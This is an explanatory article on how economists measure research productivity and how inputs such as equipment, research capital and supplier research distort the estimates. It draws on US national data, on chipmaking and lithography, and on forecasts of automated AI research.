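# How much measured progress is due to research, and how much to other inputs

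## How research productivity is measured and where other inputs enter

Research productivity is the amount of progress that a unit of research produces. Economists estimate it by dividing a measure of progress by a measure of research effort. The measure of progress might be the growth of crop yields, of the number of transistors on a chip or of a whole economy's efficiency. The measure of effort is usually a count of researchers, or research spending divided by a wage. Researchers have since applied the method to software and artificial intelligence, where progress often means that a program needs less computing to do the same job.

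Progress has other causes besides research, though. A farmer who spreads more fertilizer gets a bigger harvest from the same seed, and a laboratory with better microscopes gets more results from the same scientists. Reading the ratio as the work of researchers alone therefore gives them credit or blame that belongs elsewhere. The size and direction of the error depend on where the other input enters the calculation.

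### Growth accounting

The method descends from growth accounting, which the economist Robert Solow set out in 1957 as a way to split an economy's growth among its causes. Output can grow because there are more workers, because there are more machines, or because the same workers and machines turn out more. Growth accounting subtracts the contributions of workers and machines and looks at what is left:

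growth of TFP = growth of output − (labour's share × growth of labour) − (capital's share × growth of capital)

Economists calculate how much each input contributes to growth by multiplying the input's growth rate by its share of income. They usually take labour's share to be total wages divided by GDP, and give capital the remainder. Suppose output grows 3% in a year, hours worked grow 1%, the stock of machines and buildings grows 4%, and labour receives 70% of income. Labour then accounts for 0.7 points of the growth and capital for 1.2 points. The remaining 1.1 points are growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. If a factory with one machine and one worker adds an identical machine and worker, its output doubles and its TFP stays the same.

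Nobody observes TFP directly. It is calculated as a remainder, so it includes any errors in the output figures or the weights, along with changes that have nothing to do with new technology. For example, an economy can raise its TFP by moving workers from badly run firms to well run ones. Estimates can also vary greatly with the data used. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, cites two estimates of China's TFP growth between 1978 and 2004. One is 3.6% a year, while the other, which starts from a higher figure for Chinese output in 1978, is near zero. American data are much less disputed than Chinese data.

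### From goods to ideas

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied Solow's accounting to the production of ideas:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Many models of economic growth treat research productivity as constant. If it is, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and a subsidy that permanently adds researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

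For the United States as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of research by TFP growth in each decade, adding back the contribution of research spending, which the official productivity series leaves out. It measures the input by the national accounts' figure for investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. It divides this spending by the average earnings of men with four or more years of college to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

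Between the 1930s and the early 2000s this measure of research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth ended somewhat lower than it started. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and the slowdown in TFP growth for a factor of less than 2. So the result depends much more on how one counts research effort than on whether American productivity growth has slowed. The version that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published under the same title in the *American Economic Review* also finds falling research productivity across industries, products and firms.

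The result also depends on what one counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define the unit so that a constant flow of ideas gives constant percentage growth, and they acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that the finding follows from one specific conception of ideas. If a crop gains two bushels an acre every year, its percentage growth rate falls, so a constant research staff would show falling productivity on Bloom and colleagues' definition but steady productivity if one counted bushels.

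### The Jones law

A constant research productivity leaves no room for ideas to become harder to find. Charles Jones, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a more flexible equation in 1995, and most later work uses some form of it. Erdil and colleagues write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

- A is the level of technology, which may be TFP, a crop yield or the efficiency of a program. The left-hand side is its growth rate.
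- I is research effort at that moment.
- λ (lambda) is the return to adding effort all at once. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. Below 1 it gives less, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which progress gets harder as technology advances. At β = 1, the same effort yields half the growth rate once A has doubled.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

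Setting β to 0 and λ to 1 brings back the assumption that Bloom and colleagues tested.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. For technology A to grow at a steady rate, A^(−β) I^λ has to stay constant, where I is research effort. This means λ times the growth rate of I must equal β times the growth rate of A, so r is the steady growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. If λ = 0.8 and β = 1.6, then r = 0.5, and research effort growing 4% a year eventually leads to technology growing 2% a year. If effort stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly.

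For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and find β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity, about 5%, by TFP growth of about 1.5%. In the 2017 paper, β is 3.4. That makes r roughly 0.3, so a lasting 1% increase in research effort would eventually raise TFP by about 0.3%. They justify setting λ to 1 partly by arguing that spending already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. They also find that their main results hold with λ = 3/4.

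Erdil and colleagues consider dividing one growth rate by another suitable only for rough estimates, since it assumes close to steady growth. More careful statistical methods have a worse problem, because the data are often too sparse to support any conclusion. In many of the cases they examined, no measure of research effort fitted the record of progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. A precise-looking value of r may depend heavily on the assumptions used to estimate it.

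### When the outcome rises for other reasons

Other inputs can distort the ratio from above, by raising the measured outcome without any new idea. This is an output-side error. The arithmetic takes three lines:

- measured gain in a crop's yield: 2% a year
- gain from extra materials, such as fertilizer: 1% a year
- gain left for research to explain: 1% a year

If research accounts for only 1 percentage point of the 2% growth, dividing the whole 2% by the number of researchers gives a research productivity twice as high as it should be. The estimate of r is also doubled. If research effort grows 4% a year, r looks like 0.5 when it is 0.25.

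Measured research productivity can have the right trend even when its level is wrong. If extra materials supply half of the gain in every decade, the measure is too high by the same factor throughout, and its rate of decline is correct. But if farmers increased their fertilizer use quickly for twenty years and then held it steady, yield growth would slow for that reason alone, and part of the apparent fall in research productivity would be due to fertilizer. Judging a claim that ideas are getting harder to find therefore requires knowing whether the other input's contribution changed over the period.

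TFP is meant to guard against this error because it excludes the contributions of labour and capital, but the protection is only partial. Bloom and colleagues themselves ask how much of TFP growth comes from innovation and how much from better allocation of existing resources.

The measured outcome can also understate what research achieved. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* uses 45 years of patent records for American firms to separate two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Patents per unit of research input have been rising, which suggests that the first step has not deteriorated. Firms that patent more also still see faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has been fairly steady. Patents are an awkward measure, however. Erdil and colleagues point out that a change in patent law can alter the count with no change in the research.

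*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, relates research spending directly to productivity in American manufacturing, without using patents, and finds that the returns to research rose sharply from 1976 to 2018. It explains stagnant overall productivity by arguing that new ideas increasingly make rivals' technology obsolete, so one firm's advance partly cancels another's. If that is right, the numerator in the national ratio includes only the gains left after these losses, and researchers look less productive at finding ideas than they are.

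### When research needs more than researchers

Research also uses equipment, computers and buildings. Economists call these research capital (K), as distinct from research labour (L). Leaving K out of the denominator is an input-side error, which remains even if the outcome is measured perfectly.

Bloom and colleagues include equipment in their spending figures, but they convert all spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by a wage. At a wage of $100,000, a laboratory that spends $1 million on salaries and $1 million on instruments counts as twenty researchers. They show that this is a sound way to test for constant research productivity when the economy is growing steadily. It is less reliable as a measure of the real quantity of research. If instruments get cheaper relative to scientists, the same money buys more research than the conversion shows, and research productivity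 falls more steeply than measured. Studies that count only researchers omit equipment altogether.

Matching the input to the output is also hard because ideas spill over from neighbouring fields and because the input's growth rate depends on how broadly it is counted. The number of people working on the best chess programs, for example, can grow far faster than the number working on all game-playing software, because it starts from a lower base. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but they could not construct a research series covering electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which all contributed to the fall.

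A common way to bring equipment in is to treat research effort as a combination of labour and capital. The simplest version is

I = L^(1−γ) K^γ

where γ (gamma) is capital's weight in research. With γ = 0.3, a laboratory that gets 10% more equipment and no more staff has about 3% more research effort.

That formula assumes a particular degree of flexibility between people and equipment. Cars and drivers are complements, since a taxi firm with ten cars and ten drivers, all working the same shift, gains nothing from an eleventh driver until it buys another car. Petrol from one filling station is a substitute for petrol from another. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If equipment becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers, a laboratory looking for the cheapest mix cuts its ratio of equipment to researchers by σ%.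 Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The formula above assumes that σ is exactly 1.

It is hard to separate the effects of complementary inputs when they have grown together. For example, a field might have doubled both its researchers and its computers every few years. Its progress might stop if either stopped growing, but the historical data contain no year in which only one of them grew. A statistical estimate that includes researchers but omits computers will attribute the effect of both to the researchers, an example of omitted-variable bias.

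### Why AI forecasts depend on these ratios

AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, and forecasters want to know how fast progress would go if they did all of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, show how much the answer depends on r. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, well above the estimate of about 0.3 for the American economy. In the simplest model, fully automated research speeds itself up if r is above 1. At the estimated values for AI research, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

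The estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast alongside the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to better software may have come from the extra computing, or been impossible without it, in which case the estimates of r are too high. They also note that their r differs in meaning from Bloom and colleagues'. The spending figures in the economic studies include capital, but forecasting software progress with a fixed stock of computers requires the return to labour alone, which is lower.

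Other forecasts draw more directly on the economics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a Jones-type equation and the 4.3% growth of American research effort, rounded to 4%, to calculate that a decade of rapidly growing AI research could raise TFP about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of growth at the ordinary pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calibrates its model with σ = 0.61 between researchers and computing. At that value the two are complements, so as long as people still have to do some of the tasks, even unlimited computing cannot raise research output beyond a ceiling.

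The companies privately hold most of the figures needed to tell which picture is more accurate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that one of the biggest unknowns is how AI laboratories divide their research spending between people, data, computing for experiments and computing to run AI systems as researchers.

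## The US economy: what changes when research capital is counted

Bloom and colleagues, who convert all research spending into an equivalent number of researchers, estimate that American research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, treat research capital as a separate input. They argue that researchers have lacked the equipment to find ideas, and that ideas have not been getting harder to find.

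This result is surprising, because adding a fast-growing input to the calculation should make research look less productive, with more going in for the same output. Most of the disagreement comes instead from the choice of what to count as an idea.

### The direction of the error

Suppose that research produces progress according to

progress = Γ K^γ L^(1−γ)

where L is research labour, K is research capital, γ is capital's weight and Γ (capital gamma) is the productivity of the two together. Growiec and colleagues call Γ "idea TFP". If ideas get harder to find, Γ falls.

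An economist who has figures only for researchers will divide progress by L. The result is

progress / L = Γ (K/L)^γ

so the growth of measured productivity equals the growth of Γ plus γ times the difference between the growth of K and the growth of L. When equipment per researcher rises, the extra equipment hides part of any decline in Γ. In Growiec and colleagues' American data for 1968 to 2019, research capital grew 3.4% a year and research labour 2.1%. With γ at one third, the additional capital raises progress per researcher by about 0.4% a year. If Γ were falling 1.7% a year, progress per researcher would fall only 1.3%.

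Statistical estimates go wrong in the same direction. In logarithms, the Jones law with both inputs is

log(growth of A) = log θ − β log A + λ(1−γ) log L + λγ log K

Leave out K, and the regression has only labour to credit with what capital did. Let δ be the slope of log K on log L, meaning that capital tended to rise δ% whenever labour rose 1%, at a given level of technology. Labour's coefficient then becomes

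λ(1−γ) + λγδ

The term λ(1−γ) is the real effect of adding researchers to a fixed stock of equipment. The term λγδ is the effect of equipment that is wrongly credited to researchers. If equipment and the number of researchers had moved independently, δ would be zero and there would be no bias. With λ = 0.75, γ = 1/3 and δ = 1.6, roughly the ratio of the two American growth rates, the real effect of researchers is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.9. Doubling the number of researchers without adding equipment would speed up progress by about 41%, while the estimate predicts 87%.

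Counting only labour also overstates the returns to research effort, r, when r is calculated by dividing one growth rate by another. With both inputs counted, research effort grows at (1−γ) times the growth of labour plus γ times the growth of capital, which is 2.5% a year on these figures. Using labour's 2.1% as the denominator instead makes r about a fifth too large. The error is bigger in forecasts of what more researchers would achieve with the same equipment. The return to labour alone is only (1−γ)r, so the labour-only figure is 1.8 times too high.

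If σ is below 1, a large increase in staff alone achieves even less than these formulas predict.

### Dividing research spending by a wage

Bloom and colleagues have an answer to the charge that they ignore equipment. They use what economists call a "lab equipment" model, in which research uses up goods in general and not just researchers' time:

dA/dt = αR

Here R is research spending, measured in units of the economy's output, and α is a constant. Dividing by A, and then multiplying and dividing by the wage w, gives

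growth rate of A = (αw/A) × (R/w)

They define research effort as R/w and research productivity as αw/A. In an economy with a constant population that always spends the same share of its output on research, wages and research spending both rise in step with A, so R/w, αw/A and the growth rate all stay constant. Dividing growth by R instead would give a falling ratio even in this economy, because research spending grows as the economy does. The wage method therefore gives a fair test of whether research productivity is constant.

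How far it misjudges the amount of research depends on equipment prices. Suppose laboratories rent equipment at a price q and always buy the cheapest mix of people and equipment. With σ = 1 they spend a fraction γ of their budget on equipment, and their combined input is

I = constant × (R/w) × (w/q)^γ

So true effort grows faster than R/w by γ times the rise in wages relative to equipment prices. Real research wages rose about 0.85% a year between 1968 and 2019, according to Growiec and colleagues. With γ at one third, the wage method would understate annual growth in effort by about 0.3 percentage points if equipment prices had kept up with inflation, and by about 1.3 points if equipment had become 3% cheaper each year after inflation. Correcting for equipment prices would therefore strengthen Bloom and colleagues' conclusion.

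Alston and Pardey object to the method on broader grounds. They call it "perilous to assume labor is the only input", or to assume that labour is proportional to spending divided by a wage, especially over long periods or when comparing industries. They instead divide American research spending by a price index designed for research, which covers materials and equipment as well as skilled labour. By this measure, research effort rises about 17-fold between 1935 and 2015, less than Bloom and colleagues' 23-fold. Alston and Pardey's objection is right in principle, but national research productivity still falls 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, almost the same as the original figure.

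The spending series that Bloom and colleagues use is a yearly flow, not a stock of capital as Alston and Pardey say in another of their criticisms. It comes from the national accounts of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which records research as gross investment, the amount spent in each period.

The wage series affects the long comparison more. Bloom and colleagues note that it may rise too slowly because colleges have admitted more and more people, including less talented ones. That would exaggerate the growth of research effort, but they got similar results when they used GDP per person instead.

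Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2014) explain in *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* that, for years before 1953, BEA estimates business research spending mainly from the number of scientists and engineers employed. Dividing spending in the 1930s and 1940s by a wage therefore largely gives back the head count used to estimate it. The early data contain little information about how much equipment those scientists had.

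### An estimate with capital as a separate input

Growiec and colleagues measure the two inputs separately from 1968 to 2019. For labour, they use the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to add up the hours of people in occupations close to research: scientists, engineers, technicians, social scientists, health professionals, and mathematical and computer workers. This measure is rough because it includes many people who do no research, such as dentists and pharmacists.

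They build the stock of research capital from BEA's figures for private and public investment in R&D, adjusted for inflation. Each year's stock is the previous year's stock, less 15% for depreciation, plus new investment. The cost of using this capital for a year is the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds plus the 15% depreciation.

They measure output by the number of new patent applications. They avoid TFP growth, citing an estimate by Baqaee and Farhi that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from customers moving to firms with high profit margins. TFP also falls in some years, and a research equation cannot easily explain a negative number of new ideas.

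The equation allows σ to differ from 1 and gives each input a productivity of its own. Written with the usual symbols, it is

new ideas = [γ(Γ_K K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)(Γ_L L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Γ_K is the productivity of research capital and Γ_L that of research labour, so Γ_K K and Γ_L L are the "effective" amounts of each input. If both productivities move together and σ equals 1, the equation reduces to the simpler one with a single Γ. Growiec and colleagues fit the equation jointly with a second one, which relates spending on capital and labour to their effective amounts. They set γ to one third, a typical value for capital's share of income in the whole economy, because they know of no reliable data on its share in research.

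Neither capital's productivity nor labour's can be observed, so Growiec and colleagues have to assume the shape of each one's path. In four versions where capital's productivity has no trend or a smooth one, their estimates of σ range from 0.74 to 2.5, and none rules out σ = 1 at the 5% level. The model fits much better when they let capital's productivity follow a wave. The estimate of σ is then 0.79, or 0.76 if they also estimate γ, and it is clearly below 1. In these versions labour's productivity rises 1.1% a year, while capital's trends down by 1.6% or 1.3% a year, with large swings around the trend.

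The swings in capital's productivity explain the whole pattern of patenting over time. Patent applications grew slowly until the early 1980s, quickly until the 2000s and slowly again afterwards, while the contributions of labour, capital and labour's productivity were all fairly steady. Growiec and colleagues connect the faster growth with the spread of computers and communications technology, which universities and laboratories adopted early. This is plausible, but capital's productivity is calculated as whatever makes the equation fit. If firms became keener to patent in the 1980s, or the law made patents more valuable, the resulting rise in patents would appear in the model as an improvement in laboratory equipment.

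They then combine the two productivities into a single measure, idea TFP, which falls until the 1980s, rises until about 2010 and then starts to fall again, with no overall trend. Since σ is below 1 and the effective supply of capital has grown more slowly than that of labour, they conclude that a shortage of research capital has held back the production of ideas. They recommend encouraging investment in advanced research equipment, and not necessarily hiring more staff.

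### The effect of the output measure

The simple calculation in the table shows how much of this result comes from including capital. It uses Growiec and colleagues' average growth rates for 1968 to 2019 and measures output in two ways, as the number of new patent applications and as that number relative to the patents already in force. The second measure corresponds to the percentage growth that Bloom and colleagues measure. The last column combines labour and capital with a capital weight of one third and σ = 1.

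| Output | Growth of output (% a year) | Productivity per unit of labour | Productivity per unit of spending divided by wages | Productivity per unit of labour and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patent applications | 3.2 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| New applications relative to patents in force | 0.8 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.7 |

Adding capital lowers research productivity growth by about 0.4 points in both rows, as the derivation predicts, so it cannot turn a fall into a rise. The sign of that growth changes only between the rows, which define an idea differently. Growiec and colleagues would therefore have found no decline in patents per researcher even if they had left capital out.

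Choosing between the rows is the same as choosing whether to measure gains in crop yields in bushels or in percentages. Growiec and colleagues themselves say that exponential growth in ideas has become harder to maintain.

The table also supports the wage method fairly well, since dividing spending by wages gives almost the same answers as combining labour and capital. The agreement is partly automatic, however, because Growiec and colleagues build their capital series from research spending.

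Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that patent applications may have outpaced TFP because firms patent a larger share of their inventions, which could mean that the average patent is worth less. They therefore repeat the analysis with other measures of both output and inputs. The next table gives the results of the versions in which capital's productivity follows a wave.

| What they changed | σ | Trend in labour's productivity (% a year) |
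|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main estimate) | 0.76–0.79 | +1.1 |
| Output: highly cited patents, up to 2009 | 0.75–0.84 | 0 to +0.8 |
| Output: TFP growth | 0.60–0.61 | −2.5 |
| Labour: scientists, engineers and computer workers only | 0.81–0.84 | +0.1 to +0.2 |
| Labour: official statistics of research employment | 0.64–0.69 | +0.2 to +0.3 |
| Capital: private research only | 0.79–0.82 | +2.6 |

The estimate of σ is fairly stable and stays below 1 throughout. The rise in labour's productivity is much less stable. It nearly disappears with a stricter definition of researchers, and becomes a steep fall when TFP growth replaces patents. Growiec and colleagues attribute the fall partly to measuring relative growth, as Bloom and colleagues do, and partly to obstacles that stop firms from adopting new inventions.

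The TFP test's −2.5% is hard to interpret because Growiec and colleagues use one plus the growth rate as output, to avoid taking the logarithm of a negative number. TFP growth of 2% becomes 1.02 and growth of 1% becomes 1.01, so a halving of productivity growth looks like a 1% fall in output. Because this version of output hardly changes over fifty years, estimated research productivity has to fall about as fast as the inputs grow, or about 2.5% a year. The result matches Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen, but it mostly reflects the growth of research effort.

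The more recent optimistic estimates, in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* and in the Census Bureau's working paper on manufacturing, do not depend on treating research capital separately either.

### Why capital looks scarce

In the raw figures, labour is the scarcer input. Capital grew 3.4% a year and labour 2.1%, so each researcher in 2019 had almost twice as much capital as in 1968. Capital is scarcer only after adjusting for the estimated productivity trends. Taken at face value, those trends imply that effective capital grew by 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8% a year and effective labour by 2.1 + 1.1 = 3.2%.

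These trends come largely from what laboratories bought. If a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, its capital per researcher should grow at

σ × (growth of wages − growth of capital's rental price) + (1−σ) × (growth of Γ_L − growth of Γ_K)

The first part is the response to prices. Wages rose about 0.85% a year, while the rental price of capital hardly changed because most of it is a constant 15% for depreciation. With σ at 0.79, prices explain a rise in capital per researcher of about 0.7% a year. The actual rise was 1.3%, and in the model the remaining 0.6 points come from the productivity terms. When the inputs are complements, a laboratory needs more of whichever one is becoming less effective, so the model implies that capital's productivity fell relative to labour's.

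The size of that inferred fall is very sensitive to errors in the data. Dividing 0.6 by 1−σ, which is about 0.2, gives a gap of nearly 3 points a year between the two productivity trends, close to the 2.7 that Growiec and colleagues estimate. The division also multiplies any error in the growth of capital, labour, wages or the rental price by about five. If the data overstated capital growth by 0.6 points a year, the productivity gap would vanish, and effective capital would have outgrown effective labour.

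### What the capital series contains

There is good reason to suspect the capital series, because the asset that research creates in BEA's accounts is knowledge, not equipment. Since the market value of that knowledge is usually unknown, BEA values research "as the sum of its production or input costs", which include the researchers' pay.

Pay is the largest part of research spending. In *Preliminary Results From a New R&D Satellite Account*, BEA economists Guci, van Duym and colleagues (2024) estimate that research staff received 3.9% of all pay in the United States in 2021. All pay comes to a little over half of GDP, so research pay was roughly $490 billion, compared with $837 billion of investment in R&D that year. Nearly 60% of what Growiec and colleagues added to the capital stock in 2021 was therefore the cost of research labour, and the share is higher if it includes the contractors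 whose fees BEA records as purchased services.

The series is best understood as accumulated past research. Alston and Pardey describe the same calculation as the standard way to estimate a stock of knowledge from research spending. They cite 1,464 published estimates of the returns to industrial research, 64% of which use the same 15% depreciation rate. Growiec and colleagues justify the rate by saying that research uses a lot of equipment that wears out quickly. But most of the stock is knowledge from earlier years, which loses value when it becomes obsolete.

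This has several consequences for their result:

- Labour enters the equation twice, as this year's researchers and as the accumulated cost of earlier ones.
- The series can grow faster than the number of researchers merely because researchers get paid more. If laboratories had bought nothing except researchers' time, spending after general inflation would have grown by 2.1 + 0.85, or about 2.9% a year. The price index that BEA uses for research may remove some of this effect. Even so, rising pay could account for much of the 0.6-point remainder on which the scarcity of capital depends.
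- The estimate of σ describes how easily today's researchers can replace accumulated research. A value below 1 is believable, since researchers build on what others have found, but it does not tell anyone how well scientists can manage without instruments.
- The policy advice loses its basis. Hiring more researchers this year raises next year's "research capital", so the model provides no grounds for preferring equipment to staff.

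The two inputs also differ in coverage. Crawford and colleagues explain that BEA excludes software research from R&D investment because it already counts that research as software investment. This spending grew from $2 billion in 1990 to $62 billion in 2012, when other business research came to $241 billion. Including it would raise the growth of business research investment over those years from about 5.0% to 5.9% a year, before adjusting for inflation. Growiec and colleagues do count programmers and software developers as research labour, and computer workers are the occupation that grew most. Leaving software out makes the capital series grow too slowly, which is the opposite of the effect of rising pay, and the net error is unknown.

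A series for actual equipment would probably have a much smaller weight than one third. *Concepts, Data, and Methods for Preparing Experimental National and State-Level R&D Production* (Guci, Medeiros and van Duym, 2024) describes BEA's method for business research, in which yearly depreciation of the buildings, equipment and intangible assets used in research is about 6% of research pay. The full cost of capital also includes a return on the money invested in it. If that return doubled the figure to 12%, capital's share of the combined cost of capital and labour would be about 11%. With γ at 0.11 and the same growth rates, leaving capital out would distort research productivity by only about 0.14 points a year.

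Purchased materials, energy and services are a larger omission. Guci and colleagues calculate that research added $543 billion to GDP in 2021, about $300 billion less than total research investment. Most of the difference is due to these purchases, which would include rented laboratories and computing time. A weight of one third may therefore be about right for all research inputs other than staff, but Growiec and colleagues' capital series does not measure how much of those inputs each researcher had. If σ is well below 1, an input that takes a tenth of the budget can still limit what the rest achieves, so equipment's small cost share is a poor guide to what would happen if its supply stopped growing.

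## Computer chips: researchers and lithography equipment

The national accounts record research equipment only as sums of money. In the chip industry, we can name the machines behind the progress and the companies whose researchers designed them, so we have a better chance of working out who deserves the credit.

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in chips by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year, compounded continuously. They assume this rate held steady from 1971 to 2014 and find that the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

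### How a machine limits density

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon known as wafers. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, and a set of lenses or mirrors shrinks the pattern and projects it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The pattern determines where the factory removes or adds material. The smallest feature the machine can print is roughly

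smallest feature = process factor × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The process factor depends on the mask, the coating and the chipmaker's skill in using the machine. With a process factor of 0.3, a machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35 can print features as small as about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, which lowers the limit to about 12 nanometres. The newest EUV machines, called High-NA, have an aperture of 0.55 and a limit of about 7 nanometres.

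*Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, an article in Semiconductor Digest, credits suppliers with the progress from the contact printers of the 1960s to the 193-nanometre machines, and says that lenses, light sources, masks and coatings had to develop together. Chipmakers' own engineers contribute through the process factor. They can also print a layer in two passes, which gives finer patterns from the same machine but takes more machine time.

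Bigger chips hold more transistors but are more likely to be ruined by a speck of dust. *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2013) uses a standard formula in which the share of working chips is e^(−area), with area in suitable units. Doubling the area from 0.5 to 1 cuts the share from 61% to 37%. Chipmakers keep buying machines that can print smaller transistors because they can then fit more on a chip without making it bigger.

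In Pillai's data, Intel adopted 14 generations of equipment between 1971 and 2007, and the length of a transistor fell from 10 microns to 0.045. On a chip of constant area, that shrinkage would raise the number of transistors by about 30% a year. The other 5 or so percentage points of annual growth in Moore's law must come from larger chips and tighter layouts.

A chipmaker records a new lithography machine as capital spending, but a second copy of the same machine would only let the factory print more wafers. Transistor density rises when the factory buys a better machine, which is better because of the equipment maker's research. So the easily overlooked input here is mainly other companies' research, which a study can include by counting those companies' researchers.

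### Whose research to count

Bloom and colleagues include equipment makers in their count of chip researchers. They take the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers around the world and divide it by the wage of skilled workers, as in their study of the whole economy. Equipment makers earned $57.5 billion in 2007, and the 15 largest took 67% of it, according to an industry estimate cited by Pillai, so a sample of 11 may cover much of the industry's research. The sample leaves out research by suppliers further back in the supply chain, such as the laser maker Trumpf, which the blog Nintil mentions in a critique of the chip case.

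It is harder to decide how much of each firm's research was for chips. Bloom and colleagues use patents to estimate this. Their "narrow" measure multiplies each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that fall in the semiconductor class. This makes a big difference for Intel, whose share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Their "broad" measure includes all research spending by specialist chip firms and applies the patent share only to conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. Some versions also halve the research spending of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars.

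Research productivity falls by a factor of 8 on the narrow measure, 11 on the narrow measure with halving, and 26 on the broad measure with halving. The narrow measure probably matches density better, because much of Intel's other research went into designing circuits rather than shrinking them. It may still leave out relevant work, since photolithography has its own patent class.

If Intel is the only firm in the data, the measured fall in research productivity is 347-fold. Nintil suggests that ideas may not have become harder to find, and that some companies, including Intel, may have become worse at finding them. The 347-fold figure is weak evidence for this, because most of the rise in Intel's research spending reflects its growth from a start-up into the market leader. In 1971 Intel was three years old, accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending, and relied on equipment and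 knowledge that others had paid for.

Counting only the chipmakers' research would cause the opposite error, understating both the growth of research effort and the fall in research productivity. In the industry's early years, chipmakers built their own tools, as Pillai describes in *The Emergence of Tools Suppliers in the Semiconductor Industry*, so their research budgets included equipment development. Much of this work later moved to specialist suppliers, and a count of the chipmakers alone would miss the part that moved.

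Chips have unusually high returns to research effort. Bloom and colleagues put β, the rate at which progress gets harder, at about 0.2 for chips, the lowest of their cases. This is the 6.8% annual fall in research productivity divided by the 35% annual growth in chip density. A β of 0.2 makes r, the return to research effort, about 5, compared with 0.3 for the American economy. They conclude that research productivity in chips fell fast mainly because research effort grew so fast.

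That comparison depends on the unit used to measure progress. Density grows about twice as fast as transistor length shrinks, so measuring progress by length would cut r to about 2.6. The 18-fold fall in research productivity would be the same in either unit, because progress is steady in both.

### Separating chipmakers from their suppliers

Aizcorbe and Kortum (2005), in *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry*, assume that better equipment arrives from outside the chip industry at a given pace. Pillai also estimates how much of the change in chip progress came from equipment suppliers and how much from chipmakers. He assumes that suppliers produce improvements at random intervals, each shrinking the smallest possible transistor by the same proportion, and that a chipmaker buys only once it has fallen far enough behind. His estimates imply that Intel adopted every fourth improvement.

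Pillai measures progress by performance, the speed at which a chip runs standard programs. If T is the number of transistors on a chip and ℓ is the length of each, then

performance = constant × T^d / ℓ

where d is the efficiency with which the chip's design turns extra transistors into speed. The most profitable T is proportional to 1/ℓ², so performance rises 1 + 2d times as fast as transistors shrink. In this model the growth of density depends only on the suppliers. Chip designers can raise d, which makes chips faster, but their work never appears in a measure of density.

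The performance of Intel's chips grew 28% a year from 1971 to 1989, 50% a year in the 1990s and 23% a year from 2001 to 2008. Pillai divides each change in pace into two factors:

| Change in performance growth | Overall | Due to equipment makers | Due to Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up after 1989 | 1.79 | 2.13 | 1.24 |
| Slowdown after 2000 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

A factor of 1 means no contribution. Pillai concludes that faster innovation by equipment makers caused most of the speed-up, and that Intel's designs caused the slowdown.

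The result for the slowdown is convincing. New equipment kept arriving about every two years, but around the early 2000s Intel's chips became too hot to run any faster. Intel switched to putting several processors on one chip, which many programs could not use well. Pillai's estimate of d fell from 0.78 to 0.14. Halving the length of a transistor makes a chip 5.9 times as fast at the first value and 2.4 times as fast at the second.

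The result for the speed-up is less reliable. The product of the two factors should equal the overall change of 1.79, but 2.13 × 1.24 is about 2.6. Pillai suggests that in the early years Intel may have adopted equipment late, so that the true rate of innovation then was lower than his estimate, but a lower early rate would widen the gap.

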